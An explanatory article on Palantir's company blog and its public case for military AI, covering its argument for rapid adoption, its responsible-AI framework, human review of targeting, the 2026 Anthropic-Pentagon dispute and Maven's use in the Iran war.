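# The Palantir Blog and Palantir's public case for military and government AI

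## What the Palantir Blog is and who speaks through it

The Palantir Blog is the company blog of Palantir Technologies, an American firm that makes data software for armies, intelligence agencies, police forces, hospitals and private businesses. Palantir's staff write it, and the company publishes it on Medium, a blogging site. Much of it is ordinary product writing. The rest defends what Palantir sells to governments with three claims, all of which critics dispute: that democracies need AI in their armed forces, that engineers can build such systems responsibly, and that the customer, rather than Palantir, controls the data.

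### The company and its products

Alex Karp, now the chief executive, founded Palantir in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and others. Its first software helped US intelligence agencies with counterterrorism, and businesses became customers later. Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report US law requires of listed companies, lists 954 customers at the end of that year and annual revenue of $4.5 billion, 54% of it from governments.

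In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses paid Palantir more than the US government did for the first time, $984 million against $953 million, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*. Commercial customers worldwide brought in $1.168 billion of the quarter's $2.313 billion in revenue, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of the earnings call. Governments supplied the rest, just under half. Their share has fallen, but revenue from the US government still nearly doubled in twelve months.

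Palantir sells four main platforms. Gotham combines data from many sensors and sources into one picture that defense and intelligence users plan missions from. Foundry does similar work for organizations of any kind, such as a carmaker or a health service. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), launched in 2023, connects other companies' large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to a customer's own data and tools, so that a model can look up records and trigger steps in the customer's systems. Apollo installs and updates the other three.

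The Palantir product most disputed in arguments about war is the Maven Smart System, which the company built for the US military. Military staff use it to combine intelligence and manage targets.

### What the staff publish

Palantir said little in public for most of its history. In November 2020 it began a series called "Palantir Explained" with a post titled "Palantir Is Not a Data Company". In the post, Palantir said that it does not collect or resell data, and that it sells software customers use to work on data they already hold. ArnoldIT commented on the post in *Palantir Technologies* (2020), writing, "I enjoy once-secretive companies explaining what they are not."

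The explanation did not clear up the confusion, and Palantir published a sequel, "Palantir Is Still Not a Data Company". In a WIRED article, which globalcommunityweekly reposted as *What Does Palantir Actually Do?*, former employees said that people still mistake the firm for a data broker or think it keeps one giant database of everything its clients hold. WIRED concluded that Palantir does neither, which supports the company on this narrow point. Other product posts are for engineers, such as "Building Software for a Zero Trust World" (2023), which covers security designs in which nobody has access to anything until someone grants it.

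Other posts are ethics statements, such as "AI, Automation, and the Ethics of Modern Warfare" from 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that invites companies to answer allegations against them, published a reply from Palantir on generative AI in war that included a passage from one such post. In it, Palantir accepts that firms whose technology helps people use force have a duty to face the ethical questions this raises, and that the duty grows as the technology becomes more involved in grave decisions. That is a real concession for a supplier. It is in slight tension with a 2020 post, quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, where the company describes itself as a "data processor", a party that handles data on someone else's instructions.

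Some posts report on policy work. On 20 April 2023, Courtney Bowman, Palantir's head of privacy and civil liberties, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems alongside researchers from RAND Europe and King's College London (UK Parliament, *AI in weapon systems*, 2023). Palantir then published a post with its reflections on the session and video clips of its own answers. Readers need the parliamentary record for the other witnesses' views.

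Palantir publishes rebuttals on the blog under the heading "Correcting the Record". In January 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published a report on Palantir's work in US immigration enforcement, and Palantir responded with a post in this series.

### Who writes, and where the posts go next

Most of the ethics writing comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Engineering team. Palantir describes the team's members as engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. They build privacy features into the products, such as logs of what each user did and controls on who may see which record. They also publish research, advise policymakers, help customers set rules for their data and run internal ethics discussions. A council of outside experts in privacy law and ethics advises the team.

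Bowman directs the team and usually speaks for it in public. John Grant, another member, came to Palantir from the staff of a US Senate committee and co-wrote *The Architecture of Privacy* (2015), according to his Lawfare contributor biography, *John Grant*. So these are specialists with a record outside the company, and the people who defend the privacy controls are often colleagues of the people who wrote the code. That is a good reason to trust their account of how a control works, but not their judgment of whether it is enough, since they would be assessing their own team's work.

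Palantir often cites its blog posts in other documents. In 2023 the White House science office asked for public comments on national AI priorities. Bowman and a colleague, Arnav Jagasia, signed Palantir's *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy Request for Information*, which cites the Palantir Blog three times in its footnotes, in the same format as academic papers. One footnote links to the post about the House of Lords hearing. Another cites Palantir's own "AI, Automation, and the Ethics of Modern Warfare" to support the claim that AI can help armies obey international humanitarian law, the body of law that protects civilians in war, by giving commanders a clearer view of the battlefield.

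Palantir also cites the blog in correspondence. After the EFF wrote with further questions, Palantir (2026) replied on 6 March with an eight-page letter, signed by Bowman, that linked to the "Correcting the Record" post and to another, "Safeguarding Freedom". The NYU Stern researchers note that when critics have raised what customers do with the software, the company has pointed them to the 2020 post.

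There is nothing improper in this, and it keeps the company's statements consistent. But a post, a regulatory comment and a letter that all agree are one source, not three independent ones. The footnotes on the law of war also lead back to Palantir.

### The company's other voices

Palantir also makes its case outside the blog, and its tone varies considerably with the audience. It is careful with legislators. Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) mainly argues that military AI systems make sense only "in their wider operational and normative contexts". The company's comments to regulators are drier, with numbered answers to an agency's numbered questions.

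Palantir has less control over these settings than over its blog, where it chooses the topics as well as what to say about them. Members of Parliament choose what to ask, and they sometimes question competitors too. When Phil Morris, Palantir's head of defense AI in Britain, appeared before the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee for *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024), managers from Anduril and Faculty AI, two other defense technology firms, gave evidence in the same session.

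Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, argues mostly about how governments buy things. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in September 2024, Sankar urged the Pentagon to let private firms build what it needs and then buy the result. House rules require such witnesses to disclose their federal contracts, and the papers that the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) published with Sankar's biography list $1.16 billion in Defense Department awards to Palantir. No such requirement applies to company bloggers. Sankar has also published a newsletter, First Breakfast, since 2023, and gives long interviews. Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar* uses a format that its host describes as letting executives give a "subjective overview" while pressing them on the details.

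Karp, the chief executive, is much more combative. In his letter to shareholders for the third quarter of 2026, he predicted that every industry "will either be remade or set briskly aside", as Gerut reported. A year earlier he told investors that Palantir was the first company to be "completely anti-woke", according to Fortune (2025). His book *The Technological Republic* (2025) is similarly combative, as is a 22-point statement on the company's X account. In that statement, Palantir calls some cultures "regressive and harmful", as quoted by The Canary (2026), a hostile British outlet.

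In the letter to the EFF, by contrast, Bowman wrote that Palantir supports the institutions of "imperfect but still functioning democracies" and does not make its support depend on political orientation. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Bowman was talking about which governments the company will serve and Karp about the company's character. Still, someone who read only the blog's ethics posts would get a skewed picture of the firm. Karp outranks the privacy team, so where they differ, the team's more measured statements are weaker evidence of what Palantir will do.

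### How to weigh a company source

All of this is advocacy by a company with a stake in the answer. That stake affects its advice, though Palantir may still be right and may know the subject better than its critics do. Its comment to the White House science office lists the risks that AI poses in national security, with a remedy for each. One risk is that nobody knows who is responsible for what a system does. Palantir recommends that the government "invest in foundational platforms for AI" and in tools for governing data, both of which it sells. It also recommends contracts that require updates over time rather than a fixed product. This may well be sound engineering, and it also benefits Palantir, which sells software by subscription. Its model for how to test AI in the field is the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, the Pentagon group behind Project Maven, the program from which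 the Maven Smart System grew.

Palantir also chooses its examples. Its annual report describes four customers to show how its software protects personal data: a police agency in northern Europe, a financial institution, an unspecified European organization and a European telecommunications company. None of the examples covers the hard cases of immigration enforcement and targeting. Palantir names none of the four customers and identifies none as an American agency, although customers in the United States supplied 74% of its revenue that year.

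Palantir (2022) had already used the telecommunications company as the case study in a leaflet about the privacy team. Staff at the customer unlock hidden personal data several thousand times a day, and the software records a purpose before each unlocking. The feature therefore works at scale, but the leaflet has no figures on whether the purposes were good ones or whether anyone at the customer ever reads them or turns a request down. Its small print disclaims any warranty. In the footer of a longer white paper on privacy and governance, Palantir warns that results may vary and that any data shown is "notional", meaning invented for illustration. Lawyers add such lines to most product literature, but they are a fair reminder that both documents belong to that genre.

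Palantir's secrecy is harder to correct for than its self-interest. Palantir told the EFF that its contracts limit how specific it can be, especially for customers in secure government work. It has told investors that the same confidentiality duties may stop it from answering harmful press coverage. Palantir may therefore be unable to disprove a false charge, and outsiders can't check its defense even when it sounds reasonable.

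The annual report is a useful check on the blog because a company can be sued for misleading its investors. In the report, Palantir concedes that "we cannot guarantee that our customers will not ultimately use our platforms" for purposes at odds with its values. This shows the limits of what Palantir will promise when a promise has legal weight. It isn't evidence that a customer has used the platforms this way, since lawyers write these lists of risks to include anything that might go wrong.

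A post or letter from Palantir can establish what the company has committed itself to and what position it held on a given date. Some of these statements are specific enough to be disproved. In its letter to the EFF, Palantir states without qualification that US Customs and Border Protection is not a customer, and a single contract would prove it wrong. Palantir also says in the letter that it regularly turns down work that does not fit its values, but it names no such work, so the claim is hard to check. Product posts are also decent evidence of what the software can do, at least where public documentation supports them.

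The blog's posts are poor evidence of how Palantir's products perform in use. Customers, inspectors, courts or independent researchers with access have to establish how often a targeting tool picks out the wrong building, or whether anyone at an immigration agency looks at the audit logs. On 4 February 2026 Levine (2026), the New York City comptroller, asked Palantir's independent directors to commission an outside assessment of the human rights risks in its work for the Department of Homeland Security, and to disclose the non-proprietary parts. A month later, in the letter to the EFF, Palantir promised to keep to its commitments "even if we are unable to publicly report on the specifics".

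## Why Palantir says democracies need military AI

Palantir's case for military AI is an argument in five steps:

1. Rivals such as China and Russia will build military AI whatever democracies do.
2. Better software deters wars, and wins the ones it fails to deter.
3. Technology companies owe their success to the state and should help defend it.
4. Elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to use the technology within the law.
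5. So companies should build military AI, and governments should buy it faster.

Palantir's executives have made this argument in pieces, mostly outside the Palantir Blog. Sankar (2023) gave an early version in April 2023 in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*. Karp (2023) gave a fuller version to a Senate forum on national security that December in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. In April 2026, the company repeated the first three steps in a 22-point statement on X, which condenses *The Technological Republic*, the book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs.

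The blog comes closest to the fourth step in the 2020 "data processor" post. Karp applied the idea to military AI at a conference in March 2026. The blog's 2023 claim about AI and the law of war concerns how armies fight, not deterrence.

### Rivals who will not pause

Karp told the senators that America cannot pause, because its adversaries "do not share our reservations" and because a pause would be impossible anyway. The 2026 statement is more scornful, declaring that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*).

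This is plausible as a description of China and Russia, but it treats their behavior as fixed, when part of it is a response to what America does. A Chinese planner who reads Karp will conclude that the Americans won't pause either, and will have the same reason to hurry. Both governments can then reason soundly and still end up with weapons they have tested less than either wanted. Karp also says that the United States should seize its "first-mover advantage" whatever its adversaries do, so no amount of Chinese restraint would change his advice.

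Palantir argues that the country that leads in military AI gets to write the rules. "If we do not set the tone and the rules, our adversaries will," Sankar told senators. The argument has some merit, since a country with no military AI has little to bargain with. But neither executive proposed an agreement with a rival.

The premise is also too broad, which makes it a good reason to keep up in general but a weak one for building any particular weapon. Karp's list of military uses runs from translation and predictive maintenance to future weapons systems. States have agreed to give up particular weapons, including chemical and biological ones, while continuing other work in chemistry.

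### Whether better software deters

Karp warned that by moving slowly, America risks weaker deterrence and, if deterrence fails, defeat in "the next great power war". The 22-point statement says that the atomic age is ending and that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI.

Sankar cited Ukraine, which he visited in February 2023, as his evidence. He told senators that Ukrainian forces were using AI-powered software to resist an enemy with a decisive advantage by any conventional measure, and that they adopted new tools in days or weeks rather than years. This is decent evidence that software helps a defender, although Sankar also credited the Ukrainians' bravery and ingenuity, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. It isn't evidence that software deters attacks, because Russia invaded and kept fighting.

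Deterrence also requires the other side to know roughly what it would face. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but the performance of a targeting system is secret, and even its owners may not know it well. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that many claims about the technology's effectiveness remain untested. They add that the Pentagon has sharply cut its agency-wide testing of major weapons systems and may lack access to the data it needs to monitor proprietary ones. They also cite Ukraine, where autonomous drones from American start-ups made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. Other companies made those drones, so they are stronger evidence against the general claim than against Palantir's software.

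Palantir's reply is to test in the field, which Sankar calls "field-to-learn." Engineers give operators an early version, fix what breaks, then extend it to more units. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, because laboratory tests miss a lot, but it doesn't give outsiders a measurement of how well the product works.

More recently, Sankar has pointed to the war in Iran. In an interview quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), he said people will remember it as the first large-scale combat operation that AI made "substantially more productive". In October he said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Assuming a 40-hour week, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. Even if the figures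 are exact, they measure only the speed of planning, and don't show whether the strikes hit the right targets or deterred any government.

Karp called software America's "number one advantage" over its main competitors, but Sankar has said, as Toh and Ayoub note, that the West "has empirically lost deterrence" against China. If both are right, America lost deterrence despite having the best software. Palantir can answer that the Pentagon hadn't adopted enough of it, which was Karp's complaint in 2023. That answer preserves the premise that better software deters adversaries, but leaves Palantir without an example of this happening.

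### What technology companies owe

Palantir aims the duty argument partly at engineers who don't want to do this work. Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took it on. Karp urged technology leaders still wary of working with the government to reconsider, arguing that they owe their success to the country's markets, capital and skilled labor. A 2026 statement calls this a "moral debt" and also suggests moving away from the all-volunteer military so that everyone shares the risk of war.

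Companies benefit from the state that protects them, but owing a debt to a society doesn't oblige them to support every program its defense department runs. Sankar's 2023 version of the argument was broader than the later one. He said that the industry's debt was to the American people and "the free and liberal society that supports us", and the first duty he drew from it was not to build "extractive and predatory" products. Someone who accepts that debt could repay it by refusing a contract that seemed to threaten a free society. In 2025, thirteen former Palantir employees published an open letter criticizing the company's work with the Trump administration.

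Palantir answers this difficulty with its fourth premise, that elected governments decide what is acceptable. If they do, an engineer's doubts about a lawful program matter much less.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and lawful use

That premise was tested in 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for everything the law allows. The dispute also involved Palantir, because Claude was part of its Maven Smart System.

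The fullest record of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that AI allows surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

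Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no company should have a veto over military operations. One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander would have good reason to dislike that. But the limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon had also worked under those terms before, and had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance while they applied.

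On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, an order that, as written, covered Palantir.

Days later, Karp warned that if Silicon Valley takes away white-collar jobs and also refuses the military, the government will nationalize its technology. He also distinguished military from domestic uses, saying, "There's a difference between U.S. military and surveillance." Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, read him as impatient with companies that treat "all lawful purposes" as a moral red line. She also pointed out that losing Claude would force Palantir to rework its platform mid-contract.

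In his warning, Karp predicts what governments will do to companies that refuse, but he doesn't show that they would be right to do it. His distinction between war and surveillance doesn't settle the dispute either, because Anthropic had one objection about each. The distinction allows for limits on domestic surveillance, though Karp did not endorse Anthropic's.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing before acting. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. But the court also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. That leaves most of Palantir's fourth premise intact,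 because a government may still decide what it needs and buy from any willing supplier, though it may not punish a company for arguing in public.

A federal appeals court in Washington then voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the military considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the earlier hearing, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the case against Anthropic in particular rests on mistrust of the company.

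On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out.

Sankar told CBS on 11 October that the military had already replaced Anthropic, with no operational impact. Stan reports him saying that it now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Palantir has good reason to describe the change as painless. If it was, though, Anthropic never had much of a veto, because the military could replace it within eight months. Anthropic's refusal may also have achieved less than its supporters hoped, since Hegseth had said that other vendors raised no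 such concerns. Sankar also said that he did not regret working with Anthropic and that Palantir still does (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

### Buying faster, and buying from Palantir

Palantir's case ends with proposals for how the US government should fund and buy military AI. Karp asked Congress to raise AI's share of the defense budget from about 0.2% to 1%. He also suggested legally requiring the government to buy a commercial product, if one exists, when AI software is the core of a purchase, and to buy software from companies "whose core expertise is software". Sankar asked for investment in data platforms, faster security approvals and a preference for buying over building in-house.

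The first two premises, if sound, show that a democracy needs good military AI, and they would be just as true if government engineers wrote it. The third is that companies should help and the fourth is that the government should be in charge, but neither favors a particular supplier. Only the fifth favors companies like Palantir, and it needs separate evidence that commercial software beats the alternatives, that speed doesn't reduce reliability too much, and that the buyer can later switch to something else.

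Commercial suppliers can fail. Toh and Ayoub report that in 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets and got no effective prototype. Karp's complaint about low spending is out of date. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems alone, which is more than 1% of its total budget of $1 trillion, although autonomous systems are not the same category as AI. Palantir has benefited from the growth, with an Army contract in 2025 worth up to $10 billion.

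Toh and Ayoub object that industry leaders increasingly shape the rules for buying, testing and overseeing products they profit from. Karp's proposals fit that description. He and Sankar did also ask for more competition. Sankar wanted start-ups to challenge the defense giants, and Karp wanted to spare start-ups the cost of security accreditation. But Karp proposed bringing them in through the existing authorizations of "established commercial firms", which would make companies like Palantir the gatekeepers.

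Dependence on one supplier is the harder objection. The American military uses Maven in every combatant command, and a Pentagon memo set out plans to give it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In Britain, the Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir a £240 million contract in December 2025 without competition. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Parliament in February 2026 that the price was nearly three times that of the previous contract, according to Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). He quoted a notice in which the ministry said that "only Palantir" could run the service and that switching would carry a "significant cost".

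Wrigley and Labour member Lauren Sullivan asked for the exit strategy. The minister, Luke Pollard, replied that the data stays in Britain under the ministry's control, that Palantir cannot change anything without consent, and that the ministry keeps all its contracts under review. These are real protections, but neither reply included an exit plan. A ministry that owns all its data can still struggle to plan operations just after it stops using the software.

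Palantir's best reply is that its customers can switch AI models, which Sankar credits for the company's commercial growth. The military's replacement of Claude supports that claim, but the military kept Palantir's platform, so the episode doesn't show how easily it could replace Palantir itself. The British notice, which refers to a "significant cost", is better evidence on that question.

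## What Palantir means by responsible military AI

Palantir's case for giving democracies military AI depends on the claim that engineers can build these systems so that people still make the decisions about killing. The company explained this most fully in April 2023, in its written submission to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems and in Courtney Bowman's oral evidence. This evidence is much more cautious than Karp and Sankar's case for buying the technology quickly.

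### What Palantir told the House of Lords

Palantir asked the committee to consider military AI in its wider context, meaning the data, the operator's screen and training, and the institution's rules. It described AI as a set of tools that carry out calculations. A person has to answer for an immoral decision because software can't.

Palantir said that international humanitarian law may be a sufficient basis for governing these systems, alongside the older just war tradition about when and how it is right to fight. But it wanted governments to turn the principles into practical rules. These principles include distinction, which means telling combatants from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Palantir said that both require human judgment as well as numbers.

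Autonomous weapon systems can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates them. Palantir doubted that any general-purpose version would meet the standards society would set. It was more open to narrow ones, such as a weapon that attacks only tanks, in certain weather and on certain terrain, but said that even this might not deserve to be fielded after years of testing.

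Palantir also wanted systems to "fail safe", meaning that designers expect failures and limit the damage. In a major war, an army will want software that misses as few threats as possible, but software tuned that way raises more false alarms. A person should therefore check the results, and operators should be able to override the AI or switch it off and keep working.

Because AI models can fail when the data or the setting changes, Palantir proposed rules that would make developers like itself state the conditions in which a product works, take on long-term maintenance and product liability, and tone down their claims. Governments could apply these rules in Article 36 reviews, the legal checks that a treaty requires of states before they adopt a new weapon.

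Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then working at Fujitsu, made the best argument against Palantir's position at the same hearing (House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He proposed testing people and machines on the same scenarios. If the machines flagged fewer false targets and missed fewer real ones, he said, it would be unethical not to delegate to them.

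Palantir concedes in its submission that a machine's error rate might be lower than a person's, but argues that delegation changes what investigators can ask afterwards. They can ask whether it was reasonable for an officer to believe that a target was a combatant, but with an autonomous weapon they can ask only whether it performed within its expected error rate. This is a serious argument, but if Dear's condition were ever met, keeping the human procedure would lead to avoidable deaths, and Palantir doesn't say how many it would accept.

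### The seven-part framework

In the same year, Palantir (2023) answered a Pentagon request for ideas on responsible AI, issued through a contracting program called Tradewind. It recommended assessing every AI project in seven parts:

1. Don't use AI on problems that it shouldn't solve.
2. Choose responsibly which facts about people or things a model may use.
3. Look for bias and other flaws in the data, and correct them.
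4. Monitor results for unequal effects on different groups.
5. Keep records that others can audit, and explain how the model works.
6. Keep humans in the loop wherever possible.
7. Involve lawyers, operators, policy staff and others from the start.

Much of this would apply to a hospital or a bank as well as an army. Palantir's examples include facial recognition that supposedly predicts sexual orientation, and the links between race and disease. Checking for unequal results across age groups is good practice, but it won't help a commander determine whether a building is a school.

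The advice about data is more relevant to targeting. Palantir says that if the data is bad enough, the output will almost certainly be bad too, however rigorous the design. The advice about people is weaker than what Palantir told the Lords, which was that the final decision on a target should remain human. The words "wherever possible" in the advice allow for exceptions, which Palantir says officials should approach with "the utmost gravity".

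### From a satellite image to a strike

Palantir's submission describes a targeting process in general terms. Software scans satellite images and flags objects that might be enemy forces. It combines the data on each object with other intelligence, almost instantly producing an overview that could take an analyst hours to prepare. It may then suggest a weapon. Finally, a person decides whether the object is a legitimate target, checks for anything on a no-strike list and weighs the likely harm to civilians.

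AIP has controls that roughly match these steps, according to Palantir's *AI ethics and governance*, part of its product documentation.

| Step | Matching AIP control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags an object | Permissions limit who can use or change the model and its data | Whether the model works in this setting |
| Software combines sources | Data lineage links each item to where it came from | Whether the source is still right |
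| Software suggests a weapon | Approval steps hold the suggestion until someone signs off | Whether a better option is missing |
| A person decides | A checkpoint asks for a justification, and an audit log records the decision | Whether the person had time to think |

These controls are useful to an army, but the customer has to configure many of them, and Palantir doesn't say how any military has done so. Requiring an officer to type a reason at a checkpoint also doesn't ensure that the reason is good.

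The controls also have to handle the errors of language models, which sometimes invent facts. In 2023, Palantir released a demonstration video of AIP in which an operator used a chatbot to plan an attack. The magazine Vice objected that the company hadn't explained how it would deal with such errors. In its reply, Palantir accepted a responsibility to confront ethical concerns but didn't say how often the chatbot is wrong.

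The AIP documentation describes more practical safeguards. Customers can test a model's responses on sample cases, inspect the steps it took and hand some tasks to ordinary software that behaves more predictably. This should catch some errors before they matter. But Palantir gives no error rates there, and a customer would need them for its own model and mission.

### How much a human in the loop can check

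A human in the loop is a person who must decide before anyone acts on a system's output. The protection this gives depends largely on how long the person has to decide.

Suppose ten reviewers split 600 nominated targets among themselves in an eight-hour shift. If nobody takes a break, they have eight minutes for each target. If software doubles the nominations to 1,200, a human is still in the loop for every target but has only four minutes for each.

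If reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes as nominations increase, errors grow faster than nominations. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of nominations are wrong and that reviewers with eight minutes catch three quarters of the mistakes. Of the 12 bad nominations in 600, three get through. With 1,200 nominations there are 24 bad ones, and if hurried reviewers catch only half, 12 get through, four times as many as before.

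Palantir has a good answer to this. It told the Lords that AI can give people more time to make decisions because the software does the preparatory work. If reviewers used to spend six of their eight minutes per target gathering information, they had two left for judgment. If software did the gathering, they could review each target in four minutes and still have twice as long for judgment. So the software can make review better or worse, depending on whether commanders use the time it saves to review each target more carefully or to review more targets. Palantir said that armies should aim for both speed and quality, but it doesn't control which they choose.

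The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has also pointed out that unaided people make poor reviewers. Pirate Wires' *how the military is using palantir* quotes him on soldiers who watched drone footage for 16 hours a day: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things."

Adding a machine creates a different weakness, automation bias, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London described to the Lords as accepting the machine's judgment without enough critical thought. It can lead a person to approve a bad recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Payne and Bowman both recommended training. Bowman added that operators will struggle to make sound decisions if they don't understand a system's limits or the confidence level of its results. Training helps, but an officer will still find it hard to doubt the software after seeing it get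 200 targets right.

An audit log helps mainly after a mistake. Investigators can use it to find out who approved a strike and what information was on the screen, and engineers can use it to fix the fault. It could also help prevent the next error if a supervisor read it during the war, noticed that officers were approving targets in 20 seconds, and slowed them down.

### What has changed since 2023

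Parts of the submission have dated. To support its doubts about autonomous weapons, Palantir compared them to self-driving cars, quoting Elon Musk's missed predictions and saying that fully automated cars seemed to have hit a "plausibility barrier". That was too strong even then, because Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities without drivers.

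Those taxis operate only in areas and conditions that the company has approved, which is the sort of narrow use Palantir allowed for. The comparison now suggests that full autonomy can work within tight limits after long testing. It's still a poor guide to war, where an enemy is trying to deceive the machine.

Palantir's language has changed too. In 2023 it told the Lords that the "current or foreseeable future state of the technology" did not justify talk of AI "reasoning". Its AIP documentation now offers customers a view of a model's "chain-of-thought reasoning" and of how the system "makes decisions". The argument about accountability still holds, since a court can punish an officer but not a model, but the prediction about the technology now looks wrong.

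The company has also become more relaxed about automation. Polly Scully, its UK defense lead, said in May 2026 that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to a military "to the extent that it wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. *Special Report*, by Rozouvan for the defense publisher Janes, relays a Palantir representative's example in which the software sends a target to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

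A human still acts last in that example, but a pilot in a cockpit is badly placed to question the intelligence behind a target. Someone may have questioned it earlier, depending on the customer's procedures. In practice, then, the customer partly decides how much the process includes the human judgment that Palantir defended on principle in 2023.

### Maven in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested these ideas on a large scale. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. They struck more than 13,000 in 38 days. Officials said that Maven identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to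 the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each, because many people work at once and planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand. But if the number of reviewers stayed the same while the targets rose tenfold, the eight minutes in the illustration would shrink to 48 seconds. The Pentagon hasn't published the figures needed to calculate how long reviewers had.

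Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, also cites former officials who thought the software largely did its job but the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. If so, commanders spent much of the time they saved on more targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise warns that routine use of AI trades human consideration for speed.

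Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, defended the system to the BBC, calling such platforms "instrumental" to the American management of the war. He said that responsibility for using their output must remain "with the military organisation". "There's always a human in the loop," he said, adding, "That's the current set-up" (reported by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline). Mosley is right that a supplier shouldn't choose targets. But describing human involvement as the "current" set-up is a weaker claim than saying that responsibility must remain with the military. Having a human in the loop also didn't prevent the worst known error of the war.

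### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

The building had once belonged to the military base next door. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) recounts that older American intelligence still showed it as part of the base, although a New York Times analysis found that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. A target list could therefore have been about ten years out of date before any software processed it.

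Bloomberg reported in September on an unreleased Pentagon inquiry into the strike. The headline of a partisan newsletter's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), overstates the finding, because the investigators pointed to flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI.

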